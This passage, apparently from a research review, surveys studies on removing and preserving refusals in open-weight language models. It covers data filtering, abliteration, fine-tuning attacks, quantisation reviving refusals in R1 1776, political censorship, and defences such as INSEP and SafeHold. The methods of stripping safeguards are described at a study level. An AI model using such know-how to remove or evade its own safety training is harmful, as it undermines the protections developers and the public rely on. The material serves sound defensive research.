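| Further training on the filtered subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Further training on Wikipedia text | No change | Safeguard soon failed |
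| Passage containing the answer supplied | Answered well | Often failed |

The Wikipedia result is especially useful for distinguishing missing knowledge from blocked knowledge. The text was unrelated to the subject, so training on it could hardly have taught the answers to the model with circuit breaking. That model must have had the knowledge all along, and almost any further training was enough to unblock it, whereas the filtered models had no comparable knowledge to unblock.

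For the test with supplied passages, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but well with them, so they were willing to answer and able to reason about the material, and had lacked only the facts. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search the web, though the team points out that a person could use the same search tool directly.

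Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied passages, so the two safeguards covered different weaknesses. But no model resisted an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

Removing facts also doesn't always stop a model from working them out, as Li, Tang and colleagues found with their invented drugs. O'Brien and colleagues mixed misleading biology documents into the final stage of training, but they found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the models' scores went up on some tests.

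The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to obtain, since the multiple-choice test and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much data a real attempt would need.

Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details. When a decensored model gives useless answers about a dangerous subject, outsiders therefore can't check whether its developer filtered that subject out. Refusals on subjects such as hate speech are easier to interpret, because insulting someone takes little specialised knowledge.

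### Whether filtering protects a disposition

Filtering worked much less well when the aim was to make a model unwilling to answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had released, one pretrained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The researchers tried to make both models comply with harmful requests, and had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 requests on whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

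On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, but it was considerably more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the prompt begins with examples of the behaviour the user wants. Circuit breaking protected both models better, although in the larger models it had protected knowledge poorly against further training.

O'Brien and colleagues infer that filtering can protect against outputs that require precise knowledge, but not against dispositions such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. A readiness to comply doesn't depend on particular facts, and any model that can follow instructions already has most of the ability required, so a few examples can teach the rest. Qi and colleagues got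 a Llama 2 model to answer most harmful requests after only a few updates, whereas the filtered biology models withstood thousands of training steps.

The hypothesis also explains why Maini and colleagues, and others, found that models trained on some harmful text could be safer than models trained on none. They suggested that a model has to understand harm to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies only to dispositions.

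The evidence for this simple hypothesis is limited. The knowledge tests used models with 6.9 billion parameters and no post-training, while the disposition tests used models with 1.7 billion parameters and post-training. The filters, attacks and scoring also differed, so any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast in results. The researchers warn against extending the results from the smaller models to large ones. The compliance grades also took success into account, so they didn't measure disposition alone. A cleaner experiment would filter both a body of knowledge and a kind of behaviour out of the same model's pretraining data, then compare how much training it takes to restore each.

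Agnihotri and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they ablated models from the same collection, since the model with the full safety-pretraining recipe kept most of its refusals. But the model pretrained only on safe text lost refusals, and the models that kept the most had also been trained on text that developers added. Both studies are therefore compatible with the idea that removing harmful text does little for refusal, while adding the right text may do more. The two studies also tested different attacks, and a model could resist ablation but not fine-tuning. The doubts about how Agnihotri and colleagues estimated the refusal direction apply here too.

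The hypothesis therefore concerns filtering and doesn't rule out that pretraining can shape dispositions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more optimistic and suggests that changes to pretraining data could shape a model's propensities as well as its knowledge.

A model may not need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed whole documents for some models and only the medical words and phrases for others. A probe could still use the filtered models' activations to distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model's.

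The largest models were then trained to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained on documents with the medical words removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on other questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the successful model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would let it refuse a whole subject, but not distinguish safe from unsafe requests within it. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. Disposition and knowledge would also be harder to separate in a model that refuses because a subject is unfamiliar, since its disposition to refuse would depend on not knowing the answer.

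### Larger models and later tests

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model trained with medical words removed predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

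Filtering was less impressive at resisting further training. At the largest size, a model pretrained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one that had undergone unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining. A model pretrained with individual words removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned one. But larger filtered models needed less further training to catch up, relative to the amount of pretraining.

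In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report still smaller amounts. They too filtered out medical text, then measured how much of it a model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens, while one a ninth of the size needed 0.13 million. Filtering alone therefore became no harder to undo as models grew.

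They got much better results by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For the smallest model, the advantage was only threefold. Suppression also somewhat damaged knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

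Even the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo the suppression are only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion (about 20 per parameter) that Glarou and Jaggi used for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had resisted training on about 300 million tokens. Part of this difference probably comes from what the studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and vocabulary, but answering questions about a subject requires facts. On medical questions, the suppressed models stayed behind the filtered ones for longer than expected from the token counts.

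Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the advantage of filtering can disappear or reverse after a change to the weights that leaves the models' outputs the same. Their training runs were much shorter than the original ones. The finding makes slow relearning weaker evidence of missing knowledge, because two models that give identical answers can relearn at different speeds. It doesn't mean that the filtered model had known the answers all along, since it still had to learn them from new data.

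The case that O'Brien and colleagues' models lacked knowledge is stronger than the case that they would resist a determined attempt to restore it, because the evidence from supplied passages and from training on unrelated text doesn't depend on relearning speed in the same way. It is unclear how either result extends to much larger models such as Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, nearly 150 times as many as the largest filtered model in these studies. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the effect of size on tamper resistance as an open question for models trained on biological sequences, whose developers already rely on filtering.

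## Political censorship as a test case

Several Chinese developers release models that refuse questions about Taiwan, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and other subjects the Chinese government restricts. People have decensored these models too, so we can check whether some kinds of refusal survive more often than others. Missing knowledge is also less of a problem here than with dangerous subjects, because the facts are widely published and many of the models evidently know them.

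### Refusals and slanted answers

A model can censor a subject without refusing to discuss it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish "hard censorship", an open refusal such as declining to describe Stalin, from "soft censorship", the omission of an important point, such as describing Stalin without mentioning accusations of genocide. They counted a point as omitted if enough other models had mentioned it, so their method can't detect anything that most models leave out.

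The team analysed about 156,000 responses from 14 models asked to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% were refusals. Models from every region censored to some extent, mostly on figures from the developer's own country. Models that refused often rarely omitted much, and vice versa, so a model with a low refusal rate may still omit a lot.

Researchers disagree about whether to count slanted answers as refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) studies only open refusals, while *Refusal Steering* also counts answers that repeat a government's position.

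Whether slanted answers count as censorship matters a great deal for recent Qwen models. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked them 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four. Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, refused none, but a language-model judge gave its answers an average of 5 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). Counting slanted answers as censorship therefore raises its censorship rate from 0% to 100%. Frank warns that such judges find political evasion two to three times as often as people do, so the scores are rough. Even so, a drop in refusals couldn't show whether someone had decensored Qwen3.5-9B, because the original model already refused none of the questions.

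### Refusals that came back

In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese political censorship. The training data consisted of factual answers to prompts on about 300 topics that are censored in China. According to Perplexity's own account, *R1 1776*, human annotators and language-model judges checked the model on more than 1,000 multilingual examples for evasive or sanitised answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news report from deeplearning.ai, reports that the original model censored about 85% of sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none.

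In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals without using a fixed list of questions. Their program gets a model to name sensitive topics, checks which ones it refuses to discuss, and uses those to find more. They ran it on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in two formats, one storing each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship, while the 16-bit model refused none of them.

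Perplexity's own online service had the same problem. An engineer there confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model but deployed the 8-bit one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

The returning refusals looked like DeepSeek's. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit model left its chain of thought empty and apologised for being unable to answer. Rager and colleagues examined refusals from the DeepSeek model that R1 1776 was meant to correct, and found that 96% had an empty chain of thought. The lower precision therefore seems to have brought back the old behaviour.

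### How rounding can undo an edit

Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation, and people do it to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the basic operation. With N bits, each weight w in a group becomes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight is 0.64, so the step Δ is 0.08 at 4 bits and 0.005 at 8 bits. Fine-tuning has changed another weight from 0.300 to 0.310. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.32, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they stay at 0.300 and 0.310, but a smaller change, from 0.300 to 0.301, would still disappear.

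Some small changes survive rounding. If weights are spread evenly between rounding steps of 0.08, changing each weight by 0.01 pushes about one in eight across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by the full 0.08. The average change is 0.01, but it comes from larger jumps in fewer weights. How much of the edit's effect remains after rounding has to be measured.

Zhang and colleagues measured how rounding a model's weights affects unlearning, using methods that change the weights as little as possible. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. People who decensor a model by fine-tuning likewise want to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone.

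Rounding alone may not explain why R1 1776 went back to refusing at 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that 8-bit weights can often preserve such small changes. Perhaps R1 1776's training changed the weights so little that even 8-bit rounding erased the changes. Rounding also disturbs every other weight in the model, which might have been enough to tip a close decision back towards refusal. Rager and colleagues compared the models' answers, not their weights. Rounding both DeepSeek's original and R1 1776 to 8 bits, then counting the weights that had become identical, would show how much of the edit was lost.

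Whatever the exact cause, Perplexity's decensoring seems to have been shallow, suppressing the refusals without removing whatever produced them. This resembles the reversion to pretraining that Ji and colleagues describe, except that the model went back to behaviour it had learned after pretraining. The DeepSeek model was built on a Llama chat model that answered questions on these political topics, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's later training. A refusal can therefore survive decensoring even if the model didn't learn it in pretraining.

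The sceptics could fairly say the removal was unfinished. But it looked finished by the usual measure, the refusal rate, because the 16-bit model had no political refusals left. A refusal rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism behind the refusals is gone.

### A slant that survived ablation

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested whether ablation removes political slant along with refusal. It compared unaltered and abliterated versions of two models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The models judged 22 pairs of statements in English, in Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan), and in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China). Ko converted the Chinese text character by character, so the two Chinese versions differed only in script.

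Sixteen pairs concerned Taiwan's status, three concerned 1989, and three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In the Taiwan pairs, one statement agreed with the constitution and actual government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the other with Beijing's position. The score for a pair is

P(yes to the Taiwanese statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement),

averaged over three phrasings. It runs from −1 to +1, and a model that simply says yes more often to everything gains nothing. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and states that the Taiwanese side of the scale is his own position. The comparison between scripts doesn't depend on which side is right.

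| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, unaltered | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, unaltered | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The difference between scripts was 0.53 in unaltered Bolt and 0.51 after abliteration. In Qwen, it rose from 0.29 to 0.35. Every model scored at least 0.92 on the control pairs in every script, so the models weren't just worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

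Unaltered Qwen refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the abliterated version refused none. The abliterated version was also much more likely to affirm that the army had fired on civilians. But it still used official Chinese names for the events, such as "political turmoil", without attributing them. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. The stock phrase about "an inalienable part of China" appeared in 115 of 243 answers, down from 166 before abliteration.

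Bolt is a weaker test of ablation because it refused only one of 243 open questions before the edit, and rounding undid part of the edit. In one group of matrices stored at 4 bits, only 52% of the intended removal survived, compared with at least 92% in the others.

The full experiment doesn't support Ko's impression from a small pilot that abliteration exposes a pro-Beijing view hidden by safety training. When asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the original Bolt answered no and the abliterated version answered yes. But the original's probability of yes was already close to even, at 0.42, and abliteration raised it to 0.60. Abliteration also made Bolt agree more with statements on both sides. If removing refusal had uncovered a pro-Beijing disposition, the scores in the table should have fallen, but all six rose.

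### Where the slant comes from

Ko suggests that models learned the slant from what people write in each script. He checked 740,000 Chinese web pages from an open collection of training text. Among the pages that mentioned Taiwan, 14.5% of those in Simplified characters used a term typical of Beijing's framing, compared with 3.9% of those in Traditional characters. Neither model is known to have trained on this collection, but similar text is a likely source of the slant.

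Ko also tried to remove the script difference with the kind of method that works on refusal. He found a direction that separated Traditional from Simplified versions of the Taiwan prompts and added it to abliterated Bolt's activations. At strengths that left the model working normally, the difference changed by at most 0.02. This result fits a slant learned from many passages better than a single trained behaviour, though he tested only one model and did not try ablating the direction.

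The slant was still easy to override. A four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position raised abliterated Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97 and nearly closed the gap between scripts. Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and giving the People's Republic its full name also raised every model's scores, by 0.10 to 0.33. In Bolt, this increase was larger than the one from abliteration.

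These results support the claim that ablation leaves learned content in place, but they don't establish that the content came from pretraining. NVIDIA's post-training data include text generated by Chinese developers' models, and Ko had no base models to compare. One deflection that survived abliteration almost certainly came from post-training. When asked in Chinese whether they supported Taiwanese independence, the two Bolt versions said in 8 of 12 answers that they were language models trained by NVIDIA researchers.

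### One mechanism or several

Political refusals can be removed separately from refusals of harmful requests. In *Refusal Steering*, an intervention on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model removed nearly all its political refusals and left its refusals of harmful requests in place. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 with a similar aim, and *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the new model answered most of the questions the original had blocked, although its training also included 110,000 examples on safety and non-compliance.

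Frank's measurements may explain why this is possible. In four of five models, the direction for politically sensitive prompts was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful prompts, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.07. Deleting either direction would leave at least 98% of the signal along the other. In the fifth model, GLM-4-9B, the cosine reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but was only 0.16 at the same layer with a broader set.

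Across edits of several strengths that removed the direction for harmful requests, Qwen3-8B still refused 35% of political questions and evaded 23%. This suggests that a second mechanism produces political refusals. But general-purpose abliteration of Ko's Qwen model removed every political refusal. Frank's directions separate prompts by subject, so they may reflect how a model recognises a topic rather than how it refuses. In some models, separate recognition of harmful and political requests could still trigger the same refusal mechanism, as Yeo and colleagues found for different kinds of harm.

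Frank reports that removing the political direction worked cleanly in three of four models, but the improvement was small. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasions fell from six to four. But in Qwen3-8B, 39% of answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is hard to separate from its censorship. However, the edits subtracted a component several times as large as the one ablation would remove, and this excess may have damaged the model and caused some of the false answers.

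### Where the comparison with harmful requests fails

Censors have a preferred answer to political questions, so a model that stops refusing to discuss Tiananmen can still repeat the official account. A request for instructions on making a weapon has no such approved answer. The closest equivalent is to deflect, which still withholds the help. We can therefore learn little from Ko's results about why a decensored model would still refuse a harmful request.

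Political refusals also seem narrower. Frank found that the Chinese models refused even neutral questions about a forbidden topic, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only provocatively worded ones. Training examples can cover a list of 300 forbidden topics much more easily than every kind of harmful request. If the refusals that survive mostly concern requests that the removal didn't cover, political decensoring should leave fewer of them.

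Political refusals may not form a distinct category. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found a larger gap between political and other refusals in Chinese models than in American ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Chinese models' refusals did respond to domestic political context, though comparing existing models can't show whether regulation was the cause.

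The Llama model underneath R1 1776 makes it possible to tell which stage of training the refusals came from. This is rarely possible for refusals of harmful requests, because some base models already decline many of these requests, as Kissane and colleagues found. If such refusals returned after rounding, they could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

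## What the residue implies for tamper resistance

Each explanation for residual refusal suggests a way to make refusal harder to remove. If safety training mainly affects the start of an answer, developers could train refusals that extend further into it. If several mechanisms sustain some refusals, developers could try to create more of them. If refusal depends on pretraining, they could change the pretraining data, although filtering has so far worked better for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model than for making its refusals hard to remove. Sceptics attribute the remaining refusals to a poor estimate of the refusal direction, which suggests that developers could make the direction harder to estimate.

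Researchers have tried all of these. Most of the resulting defences work against the kind of tampering their developers anticipated, but the gains often shrink or vanish when someone changes the test.

### Refusals that explain themselves

Ordinary refusals begin in the same few ways, which may be why one direction captures so much of the refusal signal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the subject, decline, and then explain why the request is unethical. They expected this training to spread the refusal signal over more of the activation space, so that deleting one direction would remove less of it.

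They fine-tuned three small chat models on 4,289 longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary helpful answers. Before ablation, the original models refused 93% to 100% of 550 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned ones refused all of them. The table shows the refusal rates after ablation.

| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14% | 97% |

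Some of the surviving refusals may be deflections. The judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted the safe ones as refusals. A retrained model could drop the explicit refusal, write only the neutral overview, and still be counted as refusing.

Ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and only 89% of its answers were coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal had become intertwined with general ability, which would deter tampering. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only half a point on the same test and still refused 91% of the questions, so damage to general ability doesn't explain why its refusals survived.

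The team's other evidence is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which ablation reduced less in the retrained models. This doesn't explain the results for Llama. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the original model and 61 in the retrained one, yet the original refused 21% of the questions and the retrained one 93%. (Distances in separately trained models may not be comparable, because training can change the overall size of the activations.)

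The refusals may instead have survived because the direction was poorly estimated. A longer refusal starts out like a helpful answer, so the model's activations at the end of the prompt may contain little information about whether it will decline a few sentences later. A direction estimated there could capture the harmful subject and miss much of the decision to refuse. A better estimate might then remove these refusals. The study used only one type of edit, so it can't distinguish a poor estimate from a refusal signal that is spread out.

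### Practising without the refusal direction

A more direct approach is to train a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) deleted the direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trained it to refuse anyway. They left the activations unchanged on harmless requests and trained the model to help. The direction moves as the weights change, so they re-estimated it every few steps. The model could then learn to refuse only by using other information in its activations.

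The researchers had reason to expect the protection to extend beyond ablation. Four kinds of jailbreak shifted the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, roughly along the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the original value along that direction, the jailbreaks mostly failed. Deleting the direction during training can therefore substitute for running many different attacks, and it takes less compute.

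After this training, the rate of harmful answers under ablation fell from 53% to 10% in Llama 3 8B, from 86% to 21% in Mistral 7B and from 93% to 19% in Gemma 7B. Ordinary training on the same refusals, without the deletion, lowered the rates to 51%, 70% and 44%. Seeing more examples of refusal therefore accounts for almost none of the improvement in Llama, but about two-thirds of it in Gemma.

The surviving refusals also looked different. The ablated Llama model would open with a cheerful remark about how challenging the request was, as if about to help, and then decline. Ablation still changed the opening words but no longer determined what came next. This is the expected result if the training made refusal less dependent on the first few tokens of the response.

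Some jailbreaks still got past the protection when they pushed the model into Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suspect this happened because they had estimated the refusal direction with ordinary English instructions.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the practice less predictable with DeepRefusal, a method that deletes the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. It also supplies the beginning of a harmful answer and trains the model to break off and refuse. They kept the same direction throughout training because re-estimated directions had proved unstable. They report that DeepRefusal cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95% across four model families.

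DeepRefusal depends on the model generalising from partial deletions to complete ones. The method selects each layer with probability p, and each token within a selected layer with probability p, so it deletes the direction at any given layer and token with probability p². If p were 0.5, that would be a quarter of the time. The chance of deleting it at all 32 layers for even one token would be

0.25³² ≈ 1 in 18 quintillion.

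Ablating a model deletes the direction everywhere, which will almost never have happened during training. The reported results suggest that the model generalises well anyway, though Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study.

### Making the direction harder to estimate

A defended model may still have very different average activations for harmful and harmless requests, so anyone can use the difference to estimate a new direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to remove that difference. At each layer, their method measures

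d = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance),

where every quantity refers to positions along the estimated refusal direction. Suppose that harmful requests average 6, harmless ones average 0 and both variances are 1. Then d = 36/2 = 18. If training moves the harmful average to 1, d falls to 0.5, and the two groups overlap so much that their averages reveal little about which is which.

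Training lowers d while preserving the model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones. The model must then base its refusals on something that the difference between averages doesn't reveal. This deliberately makes the removal of refusals incomplete, so the sceptics' warning applies. A different way of finding what the refusals depend on might still allow someone to remove them completely.

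The study is also valuable as a retest of earlier defences against ablation. By the study's count, the developers of each one had tested it against at most one ablation-type attack. Brugere and colleagues retrained six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then tested them and INSEP against four kinds of weight edit and against harmful openings supplied by the tester.

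The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The three middle columns give a classifier's average harmfulness score for the answers, from 0 to 1. ART, like the method from Yu and colleagues, trains the model to keep refusing after a direction is deleted. Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | One direction deleted | Several directions deleted | Automatically tuned edit | Overall score |
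|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

The method that had worked so well for Yu and colleagues barely helped here against deleting one direction. It also made the model much more vulnerable to an edit that removes several directions, raising the harm score from 0.20 to 0.60. Five of the eight models had a worse overall score with the method than with no defence. It did improve Mistral 7B, one of the model types on which Yu and colleagues had developed it.

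The overall score accounts for models that seem safe because they no longer work. It is

(1 − harm) × (lowest of three behaviour scores) × (share of knowledge-test accuracy kept).

The behaviour scores measure how often the model's answers are coherent, how often they address the question, and how often the model doesn't refuse harmless requests. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003, the lowest of any defence. But the model refused 86% of harmless requests, which limited its overall score to at most 0.14, and its actual score was 0.09.

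INSEP's score averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence and 0.47 with no defence. But its developers designed the score and ran the comparison, and the attacks estimated directions from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts. They report that the defence also held with prompts from elsewhere. They didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimising against the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models, and they don't claim that INSEP would stop one.

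The comparison also used each defence's published settings, which may have been unfair to the others. The best of 100 configurations of circuit breaking that the team tried scored 0.76 on Qwen2.5 7B, up from 0.46. Picking the best of 100 results exaggerates the gain somewhat. Still, circuit breaking looks useless on this model at its published settings, but better than every defence in the table except INSEP when the settings are changed.

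### Defences against fine-tuning

Resistance to ablation seems to offer almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues tested this by giving the 1-billion-parameter Llama model 100 steps of harmful training. Afterwards, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.73, and the seven defended ones scored between 0.71 and 0.79. INSEP, which had scored only 0.15 under the worst ablation, scored 0.72, and even Booster did slightly worse than no defence.

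The result comes from only one small model, but it makes sense. A model trained to refuse without its usual refusal direction has learned another way to refuse. Fine-tuning can change the weights behind both ways at once, or create a route to compliance that bypasses both, as Wei and colleagues suspected.

In tamper-resistant training, a simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful data, and the defender adjusts the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning has less effect. Real attackers can use other data, train for longer or train differently, and the defender can simulate only some of these attacks. O'Brien and colleagues noted that safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Simple edits to the weights have also defeated several defences designed to resist fine-tuning.

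Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, so it doesn't depend on refusal. Xie and colleagues object that it tends to produce gibberish where a clear refusal would be better. O'Brien and colleagues had already found it fragile under further training.

Small changes to a test can reverse its result on whether a defence is durable, as Rosati and colleagues showed for relearning speed. A claim that a defence withstands a certain number of training steps therefore applies only to the training runs tested, and a slightly different run may break it in far fewer steps.

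### When the defender controls the fine-tuning

The strongest results against harmful fine-tuning come from the kind of service that Li and colleagues had in mind for safety reflection, in which customers supply the data but the company keeps the weights and runs the training. SafeHold, from Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, adds two terms to what the model is trained to minimise:

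total loss = loss on the customer's data + a × (change in first-token predictions) + b × (loss on a complete refusal).

Both extra terms use eight harmful requests that the company chooses in advance. The first keeps the model's predictions for the opening token close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The second trains the model to write a complete, standard two-sentence refusal.

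The researchers fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the average probability that a model would open with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. Without the defence it dropped to between 0.03 and 0.07, and with it the probability stayed between 0.34 and 0.77. For one Qwen model, the three figures were 0.86, 0.05 and 0.59, so the defence saved

(0.59 − 0.05) / (0.86 − 0.05) ≈ 67%

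of the probability that fine-tuning would otherwise have removed.

After fine-tuning, the undefended models complied with requests for malicious code 95% of the time and the defended ones 23%. The original models had complied 52% of the time, so SafeHold added refusals as well as preserving them. The undefended models also refused 59% of the harmless requests in a separate test, up from 4% before fine-tuning. This is hard to explain, because they had just learned to comply with nearly every harmful request. Something other than compliance had changed in those models, which makes the size of SafeHold's improvement harder to interpret.

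When Tian and colleagues protected only the opening of the response, by preserving the first-token predictions, the fine-tuned models still complied with 72% of the harmful requests. Adding training on the first token of a refusal lowered this to 62%, and adding training on the complete refusal instead lowered it to 23%.

In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmful examples about computer security and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 100 of them, the probability of opening with a refusal was still at least 0.6, but 74 of those 100 answers turned harmful later. On the thin-layer view, harmful fine-tuning should work mainly by changing the first few tokens. Here it left the openings largely in place and changed what followed.

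Like Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the opening tokens, SafeHold does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever fine-tunes it can leave out the two extra terms. These results suggest that the developer's loss of control over training is a large part of why refusals are hard to preserve through fine-tuning.

Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Second Key Update*, an update to the International AI Safety Report, that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature". They point out that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make models unlearn harmful material. They consider filtering pretraining data more robust, and note that it seems to work better for complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

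Clare and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect safeguards, but most of them no longer apply when someone downloads a model's weights and runs it themselves. Suppose a company's refusal training, output filter and account monitoring each stop 80% of harmful requests independently. Then only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, get through all three. Someone who runs the same model at home faces only the refusal training, so 20% get through even before any decensoring.

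### When surviving refusals protect anyone

The percentage of harmful requests that a decensored model still refuses can be a misleading measure of its safety. Suppose a test contains 500 harmful requests, of which ten could help someone cause mass casualties. One decensored model refuses 100 requests (20%) spread evenly over the test, including two of those ten. Another refuses only ten requests (2%), but they are exactly those ten. The first model fails to refuse eight of the most dangerous requests, so only the second model's remaining refusals work as a safeguard.

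Nobody has found a decensored model that reliably behaves like the second one. The refusals that have survived in at least one study include those about copyright, bias and financial advice, which prevent little serious harm. Some refusals about child abuse and physical harm may survive too, but the surveys used too few prompts to establish this, and we can learn almost nothing from them about the most dangerous requests within a subject.

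To provide tamper resistance, the surviving refusals would have to cover the right requests and also withstand stronger tampering. Safety therefore depends on the lowest residue that any practical edit achieves. For Gemma 4 31B, that is the 0.6% that Young's best edit left, and a better edit might leave less.

Someone who gets a refusal from one decensored model can also try another. If three altered versions each refuse 20% of requests independently of one another, all three refuse the same request only

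0.2³ = 0.8%

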